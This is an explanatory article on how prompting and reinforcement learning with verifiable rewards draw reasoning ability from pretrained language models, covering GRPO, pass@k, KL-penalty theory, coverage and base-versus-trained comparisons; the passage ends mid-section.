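# Prompting, Reinforcement Learning and Latent Research Ability in Language Models

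## Base models, prompting and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and can therefore write it. Developers train one in stages. In the first, pretraining, they run an enormous body of existing text through the network and adjust it to predict each next piece of text. The resulting network is called a base model. Later stages train it to follow instructions, to write answers that human raters prefer or, most recently, to reach answers that a computer can check.

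Until 2024, people got reasoning out of pretrained models mainly by prompting, which means choosing the text the model continues. Since then, the strongest systems have also been trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the kinds that score well more likely. In 2026, such systems solved open research problems. Researchers disagree about the origin of this research ability, meaning the ability to produce results that are new to a field and that a checker or the field's experts accept. Pretraining may have produced the whole ability or only its parts, or reinforcement learning may have added it.

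### Next-token prediction and pretraining loss

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token comes next. A sampling program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens, and raising it makes unlikely ones appear more often.

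Training needs a measure of how good the predictions are. The usual one is the model's surprise at the token that actually came next, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to that token. A probability of one half costs one bit of surprise, a probability of one in a thousand about ten bits. The average over text held out from training is the pretraining loss, or cross-entropy, and lower is better. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to it, which Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting AI* (2023) takes as its starting point:

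L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. More parameters and more data shrink the last two terms, which together make up the reducible loss. E stays the same however large the model grows. Barnett interprets it as the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. He concedes that practical limits, such as how much text a model can take in at once, probably keep real models from converging on the true entropy.

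The loss falls when the model gives high probability to whatever the author wrote, whether or not it was correct, so a base model continues a text the way similar texts tend to continue. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured this effect on Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code with the same next-token objective. They gave it 158 short programming tasks, each preceded by three solved examples that were either all correct or all contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and an explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The gap grew with the size of the model, which is consistent with better predictors also being better at imitating flawed code.

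The same is true of prose. In *GPT 3*, a long record of experiments with that model, Gwern warned that typos in a prompt lead it to predict the work of a careless writer. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* reports that GPT-3 sometimes mistakenly gave a character in a Victorian story a cell phone. Stories with such mistakes were the most likely to continue with the characters realising that they were fictional, which is one reason a human author might have included the anachronism.

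### The prompting period

The obvious way to get an answer from a text predictor is to write the beginning of a document in which the answer comes next. The first GPT-3 experiments did this with few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of solved examples followed by an unsolved one. The method did poorly on problems that take several steps. A network performs a fixed amount of computation per token, and a problem can need more sequential steps than that allows. Users had found a way round this by 2020. Gwern recounts that GPT-3 failed a simple maths problem in one go but solved it when users recast the problem as a dialogue with an anime character.

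In 2022, Wei and colleagues turned the trick into a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Each solved example includes its intermediate steps, so the model writes its own steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then dropped the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They placed "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and appended a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer is", to collect the result. Wang and colleagues added majority voting, also called self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought for one question and keeps the answer that most of them reach. Kojima and colleagues assembled the following scores for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

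| Prompt | One answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 12.5% | – |
| Solved examples, answers only | 17.9% | – |
| "Let's think step by step" | 43.0% | 70.1% |
| Solved examples with reasoning | 56.9% | 74.4% |

Every row uses the same network, and only the prompt and the number of samples differ, yet the score rises sixfold. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation. The gains varied by task. On an instruction-trained version of GPT-3, the step-by-step phrase raised the score on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. It made little difference on two arithmetic sets that need no multi-step calculation, and it did not improve results on common-sense questions.

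Gwern (2020) had already told GPT-3 users that July, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." One success shows that a model can do something, but a failure may come from the wording, the sampling settings or a misleading format. On the Word in Context benchmark, GPT-3 scored below chance in its developers' tests but above 70% with better prompts. In translation from French, ten worked examples did worse than two bare labels, apparently because the model continued the list as if it were a story. Absence is hard to establish from samples, but an experimenter can also look at the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. When Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity, a task with answer 0 or 1, the probabilities of the two answers stayed almost exactly equal however many examples the prompt contained. That is much stronger evidence that GPT-3 can't do the task than a few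 wrong samples would be, at least for that way of posing it.

### The superior-author prompt

If the opening of a document sets the quality of what follows, a header naming a brilliant author should produce brilliant work. This idea had some support, as GPT-3 wrote an uncanny imitation of Gwern when given a line announcing a new essay by him. By 2023 such headers were common advice. Crotty (2023) reproduced an example prompt that began "You are a world-class AI and natural language processing (NLP) researcher" and asked for a reading list, but some people hoped such headers would produce much more.

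Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, tried the idea on research. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend). The model continued with a paragraph saying that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report", which names an alignment research group, in front of the title, the model announced a full solution and described what the report would contain, but did not supply the solution. These were first attempts, and the model had already had training beyond pretraining. The base version mostly repeated itself at the temperature they used, but it too seemed to predict that a text with the bare title would not contain a full solution.

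On their explanation, a model prompted with a heading predicts which document would plausibly appear under it. A title that promises a definitive textbook on an unsolved problem fits an April Fools' joke at least as well as a real breakthrough. And if no living author could plausibly do the task, a prompt set in the present will not bring out the ability, even if the model has it. Dating the document in the future might avoid this limit, but Hubinger and colleagues found that an earlier GPT-3 model often classified newspaper text as inauthentic once it carried a date after 2022, and they guessed that such models treat text from the future as fiction. The failure of the superior-author prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked research ability. It does show that a low pretraining loss does not guarantee that prompting can bring out the abilities that produced it.

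### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, are reasoning models, which their developers trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the main driver of such models. A program compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs its code against unit tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Nobody has to label the outputs by hand or write out the reasoning for the model to copy. Developers often start from a model already trained on worked solutions, but they can also start directly from the base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

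A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). With right-or-wrong rewards, one round goes as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 64.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Each answer receives an advantage: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
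4. An update to the network raises the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. The next round samples from the updated model.

DeepSeek's original version of GRPO took its scores from a second, learned model. GRPO counts as RLVR when the scores come from a plain verifier, the form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. PPO, the algorithm that preceded GRPO, needed another network of similar size to estimate the score the model was likely to get. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this saves memory, and that it also explains why GRPO often uses far more samples per question, since an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers in its group.

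In the third step, if half of the 64 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, it gets about +7.9 and the other 63 get about −0.13 each, so a rare success has a large effect on the update. If all 64 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When the model solves a question in 0.5% of attempts, about 27% of groups contain a right answer. Training can therefore reinforce only what the current model sometimes produces. But the model changes from round to round, so it may later produce answers that it couldn't at the start.

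The update gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when faulty reasoning ends in a lucky guess, the faulty reasoning is reinforced too. A clipping rule limits how far one update can shift a token's probability. The original algorithm also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Some recent work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits this penalty, which leaves the model freer to move away from its starting point.

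### Counting attempts: pass@k

Whether a base model can already solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

One task in HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote to test Codex, is to write a function that restores a string after another function has rotated its characters in groups of three. The largest Codex model solved it in about 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 39% in 100 attempts, 72% in 256 and 99% in 1,024. Someone who samples once will almost certainly conclude that the model cannot do the task.

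In practice nobody knows p. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n attempts per problem (they used 200), counted the number c that were correct, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible k-sized draws that contain no correct attempt. One batch of 200 attempts is enough to estimate pass@k for every k up to 200. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example in which 50 of 200 attempts pass, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 exceeds 0.94. This estimator is unbiased, whereas putting the observed rate c/n into the simpler formula gives a result that is too low on average. For the rotation task and k = 100, the estimator gives 0.50 after a batch with one success and 0 after a batch with none, but over many batches its estimates average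 out to the true 39%.

A high pass@k score is useful in practice only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used unit tests to select from 100 attempts. It solved 44.5% when they instead selected the attempt with the highest average probability per token. Majority voting can also miss correct attempts, since it finds only answers that come up often. Yue and colleagues therefore use pass@k to study the limits of what a model can solve, not its practical usefulness.

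### What "latent" can mean

The number of attempts, k, needs a limit, because without one every ability is latent in every model. A language model gives each token a probability above zero, so any text will turn up eventually unless the sampling program cuts off unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues note that even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large. Producing a particular text of 1,000 tokens this way, from a vocabulary of 50,000, would take around 10^4,699 attempts. Pretraining improves these odds enormously. Gwern read roughly 50 to 100 poems by the largest GPT-2 to find one worth keeping, and three to five by GPT-3. The probability a model gives to good answers is called its coverage, and higher coverage means fewer attempts to find one.

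Training needs a limit for the same reason. Chen and colleagues offered an early definition in which a model is capable of a task, possibly in latent form, if prompting, or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, can make it perform the task. They also allowed any other technique that draws on latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities", which is circular because the distinction between latent and new capabilities is what is in dispute. Stating a budget avoids this problem. An ability is then latent if a base model rarely shows it by default but does show it within a given number of attempts or after a given small amount of training.

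The rise of reasoning models has three possible explanations. The simplest is that base models had latent research ability that nobody had elicited. On this view, they could already produce good answers in a feasible number of attempts, and reinforcement learning made those answers common. Researchers call this sharpening, which means moving probability toward answers the base model could already produce, without adding new ones. If this is right, a base model given enough attempts will solve whatever its trained descendant solves. DeepSeek's researchers leaned toward this explanation of their own early results, because reinforcement learning had improved the model's majority-vote accuracy but not its pass@k.

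Another possibility is that the component skills were latent and training combined them. Chen and colleagues took 13 simple string operations, such as converting to lowercase or removing every third character, and asked Codex for programs that chained several together. Each added operation cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three. If that rate held, ten more operations would cut it by a factor of between 1,000 and 59,000, and a model that could perform every operation would almost never produce the full chain. Reinforcement learning could build up to long chains if shorter ones earned rewards first. If this explanation is right, base models should manage the components but fail at the combination in any practical number of attempts, while trained models should succeed at both. The boundary between this and plain elicitation depends on how many attempts are practical, since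 a laboratory with an automatic checker could find one success in 50,000 but someone who has to read every attempt could not.

The third interpretation is that the base model lacked the ability until training added it. The base model would then also fail at essential components of the ability, and neither many attempts nor light training would bring them out. This is the hardest of the three interpretations to establish because, as Gwern's remark implies, when a base model fails, a better prompt or a larger sample might still have succeeded.

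This matters to forecasters because some of them predict when transformative AI will arrive by extrapolating pretraining loss. Transformative AI here means AI that speeds up economic and scientific progress across society. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) states their argument that a model whose papers are very hard to tell from a talented scientist's must be able to do that scientist's research. If reinforcement learning supplies part of that ability, or if a model can have a low loss and an ability that nobody manages to elicit, extrapolating the loss curve alone will give the wrong date.

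## What theory says reinforcement learning can draw from a pretrained model

### Problems the model never solves

A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so its progress on a hard problem depends on how often a group contains a success. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 16 attempts contains a right answer about 1.6% of the time, so the model needs about 63 groups, on average, to get one it can learn from. At 1 in a million, it needs about 62,500. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, as a result, a model gets the least signal from problems just beyond its reach, where it has the most to learn.

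*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a direct test that rewarded a model for producing a particular quotation. Training success depended strongly on how likely the model was to produce the quotation before training. Models that almost never produced it, including an unmodified Qwen3-8B Base, failed to learn it at all.

This limit applies to each problem separately, and training can overcome it. Practice on easier problems may make a model better at harder ones, and, as *TailSFT* (2026) notes, a problem's initial success rate determines only the signal available before such transfer. A teacher's solutions can also help. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues took 20 problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran ordinary GRPO. On average over five models and three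 maths benchmarks, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions carry information that the model may not have had, so the gain is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning finds unaided, but it suggests that a few examples are enough to restore the signal.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Suppose that right answers do turn up. Theorists usually analyse training with a drift penalty like the one in the original GRPO, measured from the base model. Such training maximises

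average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the base probability. The constant β sets the price of each unit of divergence. This objective has an exact optimum, from which Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, argue that RLVR is inherently conservative:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/β)

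(Their β is the inverse of this one, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.) When the reward is 1 or 0, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05.

| Base model's success rate | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | over 99.9% |
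| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% |

The line between abilities that training can bring out and abilities that it can't depends on β. It appears sharp at β = 0.1, but halving β moves it by more than four orders of magnitude. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the base model restricted to its right answers, which succeeds every time however rare those answers were. This formula applies only if training can find the optimum. In practice, training has to find right answers by sampling, and few training runs could make a billion attempts at one problem. The no-signal problem is therefore the more basic limit, and the penalty adds to it.

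The formula also implies that training does not change the relative probabilities of correct answers. If the base model gives a textbook proof 1,000 times the probability of an original one, and the checker accepts both, the optimum keeps that ratio. The original proof becomes more common, but a right-or-wrong reward does not favour it over the textbook proof.

A later version of Wu and colleagues' paper proves that, at this optimum, expected pass@k cannot fall for any k. So if a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts, the cause must be something the formula leaves out. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) identifies one possible cause. The penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much, but a weak penalty pulls the model back strongly only after the probability of the best answers has collapsed. This result holds even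 for an idealised learner with exact gradients and a separate adjustable number for every answer.

Another candidate is interference between problems, since one network has to solve them all. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In this account, training on some problems shifts the choice of strategy on similar ones. If the strategies that training favours don't work on a new problem, the model gets worse at it. If they do work and the base model rarely used them, the model gets better without any new strategy. Making the penalty tiny preserves the base model's preferences among valid strategies, but removing it makes the model collapse onto those that were most probable to begin with.

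Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after training on 48,000 maths problems, sampling 16 answers per question on 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search. These strategies may not be new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time.

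### The invisible leash

Wu and colleagues' title refers to a stronger claim, that RLVR keeps a model within the range of its base model. Their theorem states that if the base model gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, the trained model does too, because the model learns only from answers it samples and it never samples that one. So even with unlimited attempts, the trained model cannot solve any problem that the base model couldn't.

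The proof assumes that the model gives some outputs a probability of exactly zero and that it trains only on its own samples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions rarely hold. A real language model gives every token a probability above zero, so the theorem, taken literally, doesn't rule out any output.

They therefore offer a practical version. It treats an answer as out of reach if its base probability is below a cutoff, such as 1 in 10,000, and limits the probability such an answer can have after one more update:

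new probability ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × exp(1/β) × (τ + √(2δ))

Here τ is the cutoff, δ is the KL divergence from the base model before the update, and γ is the share of probability set aside for deliberate exploration. A bound on a probability is informative only if it is below 1. With β = 0.1 and a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the right-hand side is above 2 even for a model that has not moved from the base model. At any β it reaches 1 once the divergence reaches 0.5, while raising a success rate from 0.001 to 0.96 takes a divergence of about 6.4. The bound therefore constrains training only when the penalty is strong and the model hardly changes, and it does not limit the large changes that are in dispute. Wu and colleagues later softened their claim, changing "May Not" in the subtitle "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "May or May Not".

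Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, support the limit more rigorously by counting the attempts training needs instead of looking for answers with zero probability. They study a simplified model that chooses each token using fixed features of the text. If the base model produces the correct answer with probability α, the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does no better than random guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. They show that in the worst case no training method that checks only final answers avoids this.

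When each step is checked, the number of attempts needed no longer grows exponentially with the length of the answer. For an answer of 20 tokens with ten options for each, blind guessing takes around 10^20 attempts if only the final answer is checked, but around 200 guesses if every token is checked. How far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base abilities therefore depends on the reward as well as on the base model. But a reliable check on each step is much harder to obtain than a known final answer, and these results concern the worst case for a model whose features never change.

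### Many small decisions

As with Codex's chains of string operations, a whole solution can be very improbable even though no part of it is. Suppose a problem takes twenty independent decisions and the model gets each right 60% of the time. It gets all twenty right about 4 times in 100,000. If training raises the rate for each decision to 90%, the model solves the problem 12% of the time, more than 3,000 times as often. Training has only modestly sharpened each decision, since the right option was already the model's most likely choice, but the improvement on the whole task looks like a new ability. Wu and colleagues' example cutoff for counting a solution as within a model's reach is 1 in 10,000, so this solution was below the cutoff before training and well above it afterward.

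Training still faces the no-signal problem in getting from one to the other. At a success rate of 4 in 100,000, only about one in 1,700 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. But attempts at a problem with five such decisions succeed 8% of the time, so 73% of groups contain a success. If practice on short problems raises the reliability of each decision to 75%, and the improvement carries over, attempts at the long problem succeed 0.3% of the time and one group in twenty contains a success. Training can then work on the long problem directly. If the decisions in long problems are of a different kind, the improvement may not carry over, and training on them would still have too few successes to learn from.

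*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) works out when a model can learn the right sequence of steps from a check on its final answer alone. The paper assumes that the model already has a fixed set of skills and chooses one at each step, and that training changes only these choices. The outcome depends on the task-advantage ratio, which is the chance of final success when the model picks a given skill at a given step, divided by the chance when it doesn't. Training makes a choice more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. When the correct skill has a clear advantage at every step, training finds the full sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of the sequence's length. Otherwise, training can take exponentially long or settle on a wrong sequence that passes the check often enough.

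The ratio depends on the base model as well as on the problem. Suppose a chain with a mistake still reaches the right answer by luck 1% of the time in the twenty-decision problem. For a model that is 60% reliable on each decision, getting one particular decision right raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.006%, a difference that would be hard to detect among the lucky guesses during training. For a model that is 90% reliable, it raises the chance from 1% to 14%. Better pretraining can therefore make a problem that is barely learnable with RLVR easy to learn, even if neither base model solves it reliably.

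### Checking and trying again

Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University try to reconcile the sharpening view with the view that training finds new solutions. They accept that RLVR mostly sharpens when answers are short (under about 8,000 tokens), the training problems are narrow and the reward covers only the final answer. Under those conditions, the easiest way to earn more reward is to repeat what has already worked. In their earlier work, training this way on 12,000 maths problems rarely produced solutions to hard problems that the base model had never solved in many attempts. Rewarding intermediate progress worked better, which fits Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's result about checking each step.

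On this account, training goes beyond sharpening when it teaches a model to chain skills it already has, such as solving a subproblem, checking a step and revising a plan. Chaining helps when the model is better at one skill than at another. The main example is the verification-generation gap, which means that many models recognise a right answer more reliably than they produce one. A model with this gap is more likely to end with a correct answer if it proposes a solution, checks it and tries again, so reinforcement learning makes such responses more common and longer. The base model would hardly ever write such a long, coherent chain.

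*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of the effect. If each guess independently fails with probability p and the language model always recognises a right answer, the probability that all k guesses in one chain of thought fail is p^k. When p is 0.9, a single guess is right 10% of the time, and at least one of twenty is right 88% of the time, although the language model has not become better at guessing.

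Reinforcement learning lengthens the chain of thought partly by penalizing wrong answers. The penalty also makes the model less likely to stop where a wrong answer stopped, and some of the lost probability shifts to continuing with another check. When Setlur and colleagues removed the updates from wrong answers, the number of attempts and the length of the answers levelled off.

Setlur and colleagues tested the role of the gap between checking and finding answers with a small model, Llama 3.2-3B. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The model was better at checking an equation than at finding one. Its answers grew longer during training, and its accuracy kept rising as the length limit rose. Progress soon stalled on multiplying long numbers, where the base model could hardly check its own work. After they first trained the model on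 multiplication solutions that included checks, longer answers helped there too.

The p^k model alone does not establish that training goes beyond the base model, because twenty separate attempts by the base model, with a perfect checker to pick the right one, would also succeed 88% of the time. In this form, chaining puts into a single answer a search that a user could have run from outside. Training goes further only if later guesses benefit from earlier ones. Setlur and colleagues' trained version of Qwen3-1.7B offers some evidence of this. On the problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, its score with one attempt rose from 35.5% to 43.8%, and its score with 32 attempts rose from 65.2% to 67.2%. They interpret the second gain as more than sharpening, but it is small, and 32 attempts are too few to find the limits of the original model.

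### The Coverage Principle

All of these arguments start from the base model's coverage of good answers, which has to come from pretraining. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how next-token training produces this coverage and why pretraining loss is a poor guide to it. Its measure, the coverage profile at N, is the share of answers drawn from a reference source, such as the distribution behind the training data, to which the model gives less than 1/N of the source's probability. A lower share means better coverage.

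Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a checker picks the best of N attempts. Up to constant factors, the profile at N equals the amount by which best-of-N falls short of the reference. If the model gives good answers a hundredth of the source's probability, about a hundred times as many attempts will make up for it, but no practical number of attempts will make up for a billionth.

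Pretraining loss doesn't capture this distinction, because it is an average. Apart from the entropy of the text, the loss over whole answers is the average logarithm of the ratio between the source's probability and the model's. For example, two models could have the same average on a source that always answers correctly. Model A gives the right answers a twentieth of the source's probability on every question. Model B matches the source on nine questions out of ten, and on the tenth gives the right answers less than a trillionth of its probability. Both averages are about 3 in natural logarithms. With one attempt per question, A solves 5% of the questions and B solves 90%. With 100 attempts, A solves over 99% and B still solves 90%. A is also the better starting point for reinforcement learning, because it has a signal to learn from on every question.

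In an experiment on reasoning about graphs, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that the divergence from the source kept falling with the loss during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than the divergence did.

A low enough loss guarantees good coverage, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The number of attempts it requires grows exponentially with the model's divergence from the source over the whole answer, which adds up token by token. A divergence of just 0.01 per token becomes 10 over 1,000 tokens. By this formula, coming within 10% of the best possible score would then take about e^100 attempts, or 10^43, which is far more than real models need.

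Chen, Huang and colleagues' explanation is that next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves the loss. When a model gives a training example less than 1/N of the probability the source gives it, the model's loss on that example is at least log N higher than the source's. A model that misses many examples in this way fits the training data badly, so training favours one that misses fewer. A few extreme misses can still make the average loss very high. Suppose an event happens once in 10,000 cases and a model learns from 1,000 cases. The model will probably never see the event, and if it gives the event zero probability, its expected loss is infinite, even though it misses only one case in 10,000. For the best-fitting model, Chen, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the share of missed answers that barely depends on answer length, and part of that limit shrinks further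 as N grows.

The principle applies to what the training data already covers. Chen, Huang and colleagues assume that the source of the training data gives good answers to the task with reasonable probability, and that a model of the chosen type could match that source exactly. The first assumption is plausible for exam problems. But no text in the data contains the solution to an open research problem, so whether the source covers it depends on how far one can extrapolate from existing texts. The proof that coverage is necessary also applies only to best-of-N. Chen, Huang and colleagues cite ample evidence that current reinforcement learning can fail without coverage, but they state that its minimal requirements are unknown.

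### What theory leaves to experiment

In these results, the effect of training depends on quantities that nobody can derive from theory: how often the base model produces a whole solution, how reliable its component skills are, and how far practice on one problem carries over to another. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring the first two before training. The three explanations of reasoning models then predict different results. If whole solutions are latent, training should mainly raise success with few attempts. If only the skills are latent, successful training should also raise success with many attempts. If the skills are missing, RLVR should fail until other training supplies them. Experiments that teach models separate skills and then reward combining them can test these predictions.

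Both measurements have limits. When a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about one in 170 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, which is enough for the model to learn from over a long training run. Testing the skills separately requires a list of the skills that a solution needs. The experimenter writes this list for a synthetic task, but there is no agreed list for research. Qu warns that a model may fail a test of a supposedly necessary skill because the list is wrong or because the test presents the skill in an unfamiliar way.

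## Comparing base and trained models over many attempts

The most direct test of these explanations is to give a model many attempts at the same problems before and after reinforcement learning. If the trained model's lead disappears with more attempts, that suggests sharpening, while a lasting lead suggests something more. Several groups have run this test since April 2025, with conflicting results. Some started from a base model and others from a model that had already learned from worked solutions, so "starting model" is a more accurate term for the model before reinforcement learning.

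### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues made the first broad comparison. For mathematics, they tested models that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO directly from the base models of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The project used training problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and rewarded only correct final answers. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with strong scores on AIME 2024.

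Each base model and its trained counterpart received the same prompt, without solved examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. Sampling used a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, those making up the last 5% of probability. Each problem got between 128 and 1,024 attempts.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two trained models, Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B, initially led by up to 30 points on AIME 2024 but eventually fell behind.

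The trained models mostly solved problems that their base models could also solve. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Training made success more frequent on many problems, but it eliminated the base model's occasional successes on four.

The pattern was the same in programming. One of the two trained programming models started from an instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on 12,000 problems. On a stretch of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed. These results are stronger evidence because a program has to pass every unit test, which is nearly impossible by luck.

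Yue and colleagues also examined whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. They collected 16 answers from each model to two AIME problems and computed the base model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so a low value means the model assigns the text a high probability. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they were the kind of answer the base model tends to write.

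This suggests that training had not given the model a new way of writing solutions. It is weaker evidence about single decisive steps, because perplexity is an average over tokens. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4% but makes the whole answer a million times less likely.

The trained models' less varied output only partly explains why they lose at large k. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its scores with many attempts improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

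### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, the checker grades only the final answer, which a model can get right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Language models do not guess uniformly, but they get more lucky hits when their wrong answers vary more, and training reduces that variety. Wu and colleagues found that the entropy of the final answers over 32 attempts per question fell from 1.61 in the base model to 0.61 in DAPO-32B, while accuracy rose from 43% to 61%. Some of the base models' advantage at large k could therefore come from guessing a wider range of answers.

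Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They took the GSM8K problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and read every attempt that ended in the right answer. The base model had solved 25 such problems, and on 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The trained model had valid reasoning on 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed the problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model had solved seven of the hard ones. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution, compared with four of six for the trained model. The samples are small, but they suggest that most of the base model's rare successes came from valid reasoning.

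Whether a solution counts as correctly reasoned depends on how strict the reader is. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions as correct, one of them to a problem that asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The base model eventually sets up the right equation but makes two addition errors. It gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 for the sum of the four ownership totals, and 805 instead of 905 for the sum of the amounts to subtract. The errors cancel, so the model still gets the correct answer, 73.

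Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the stricter test systematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each one several times. They manually checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems.

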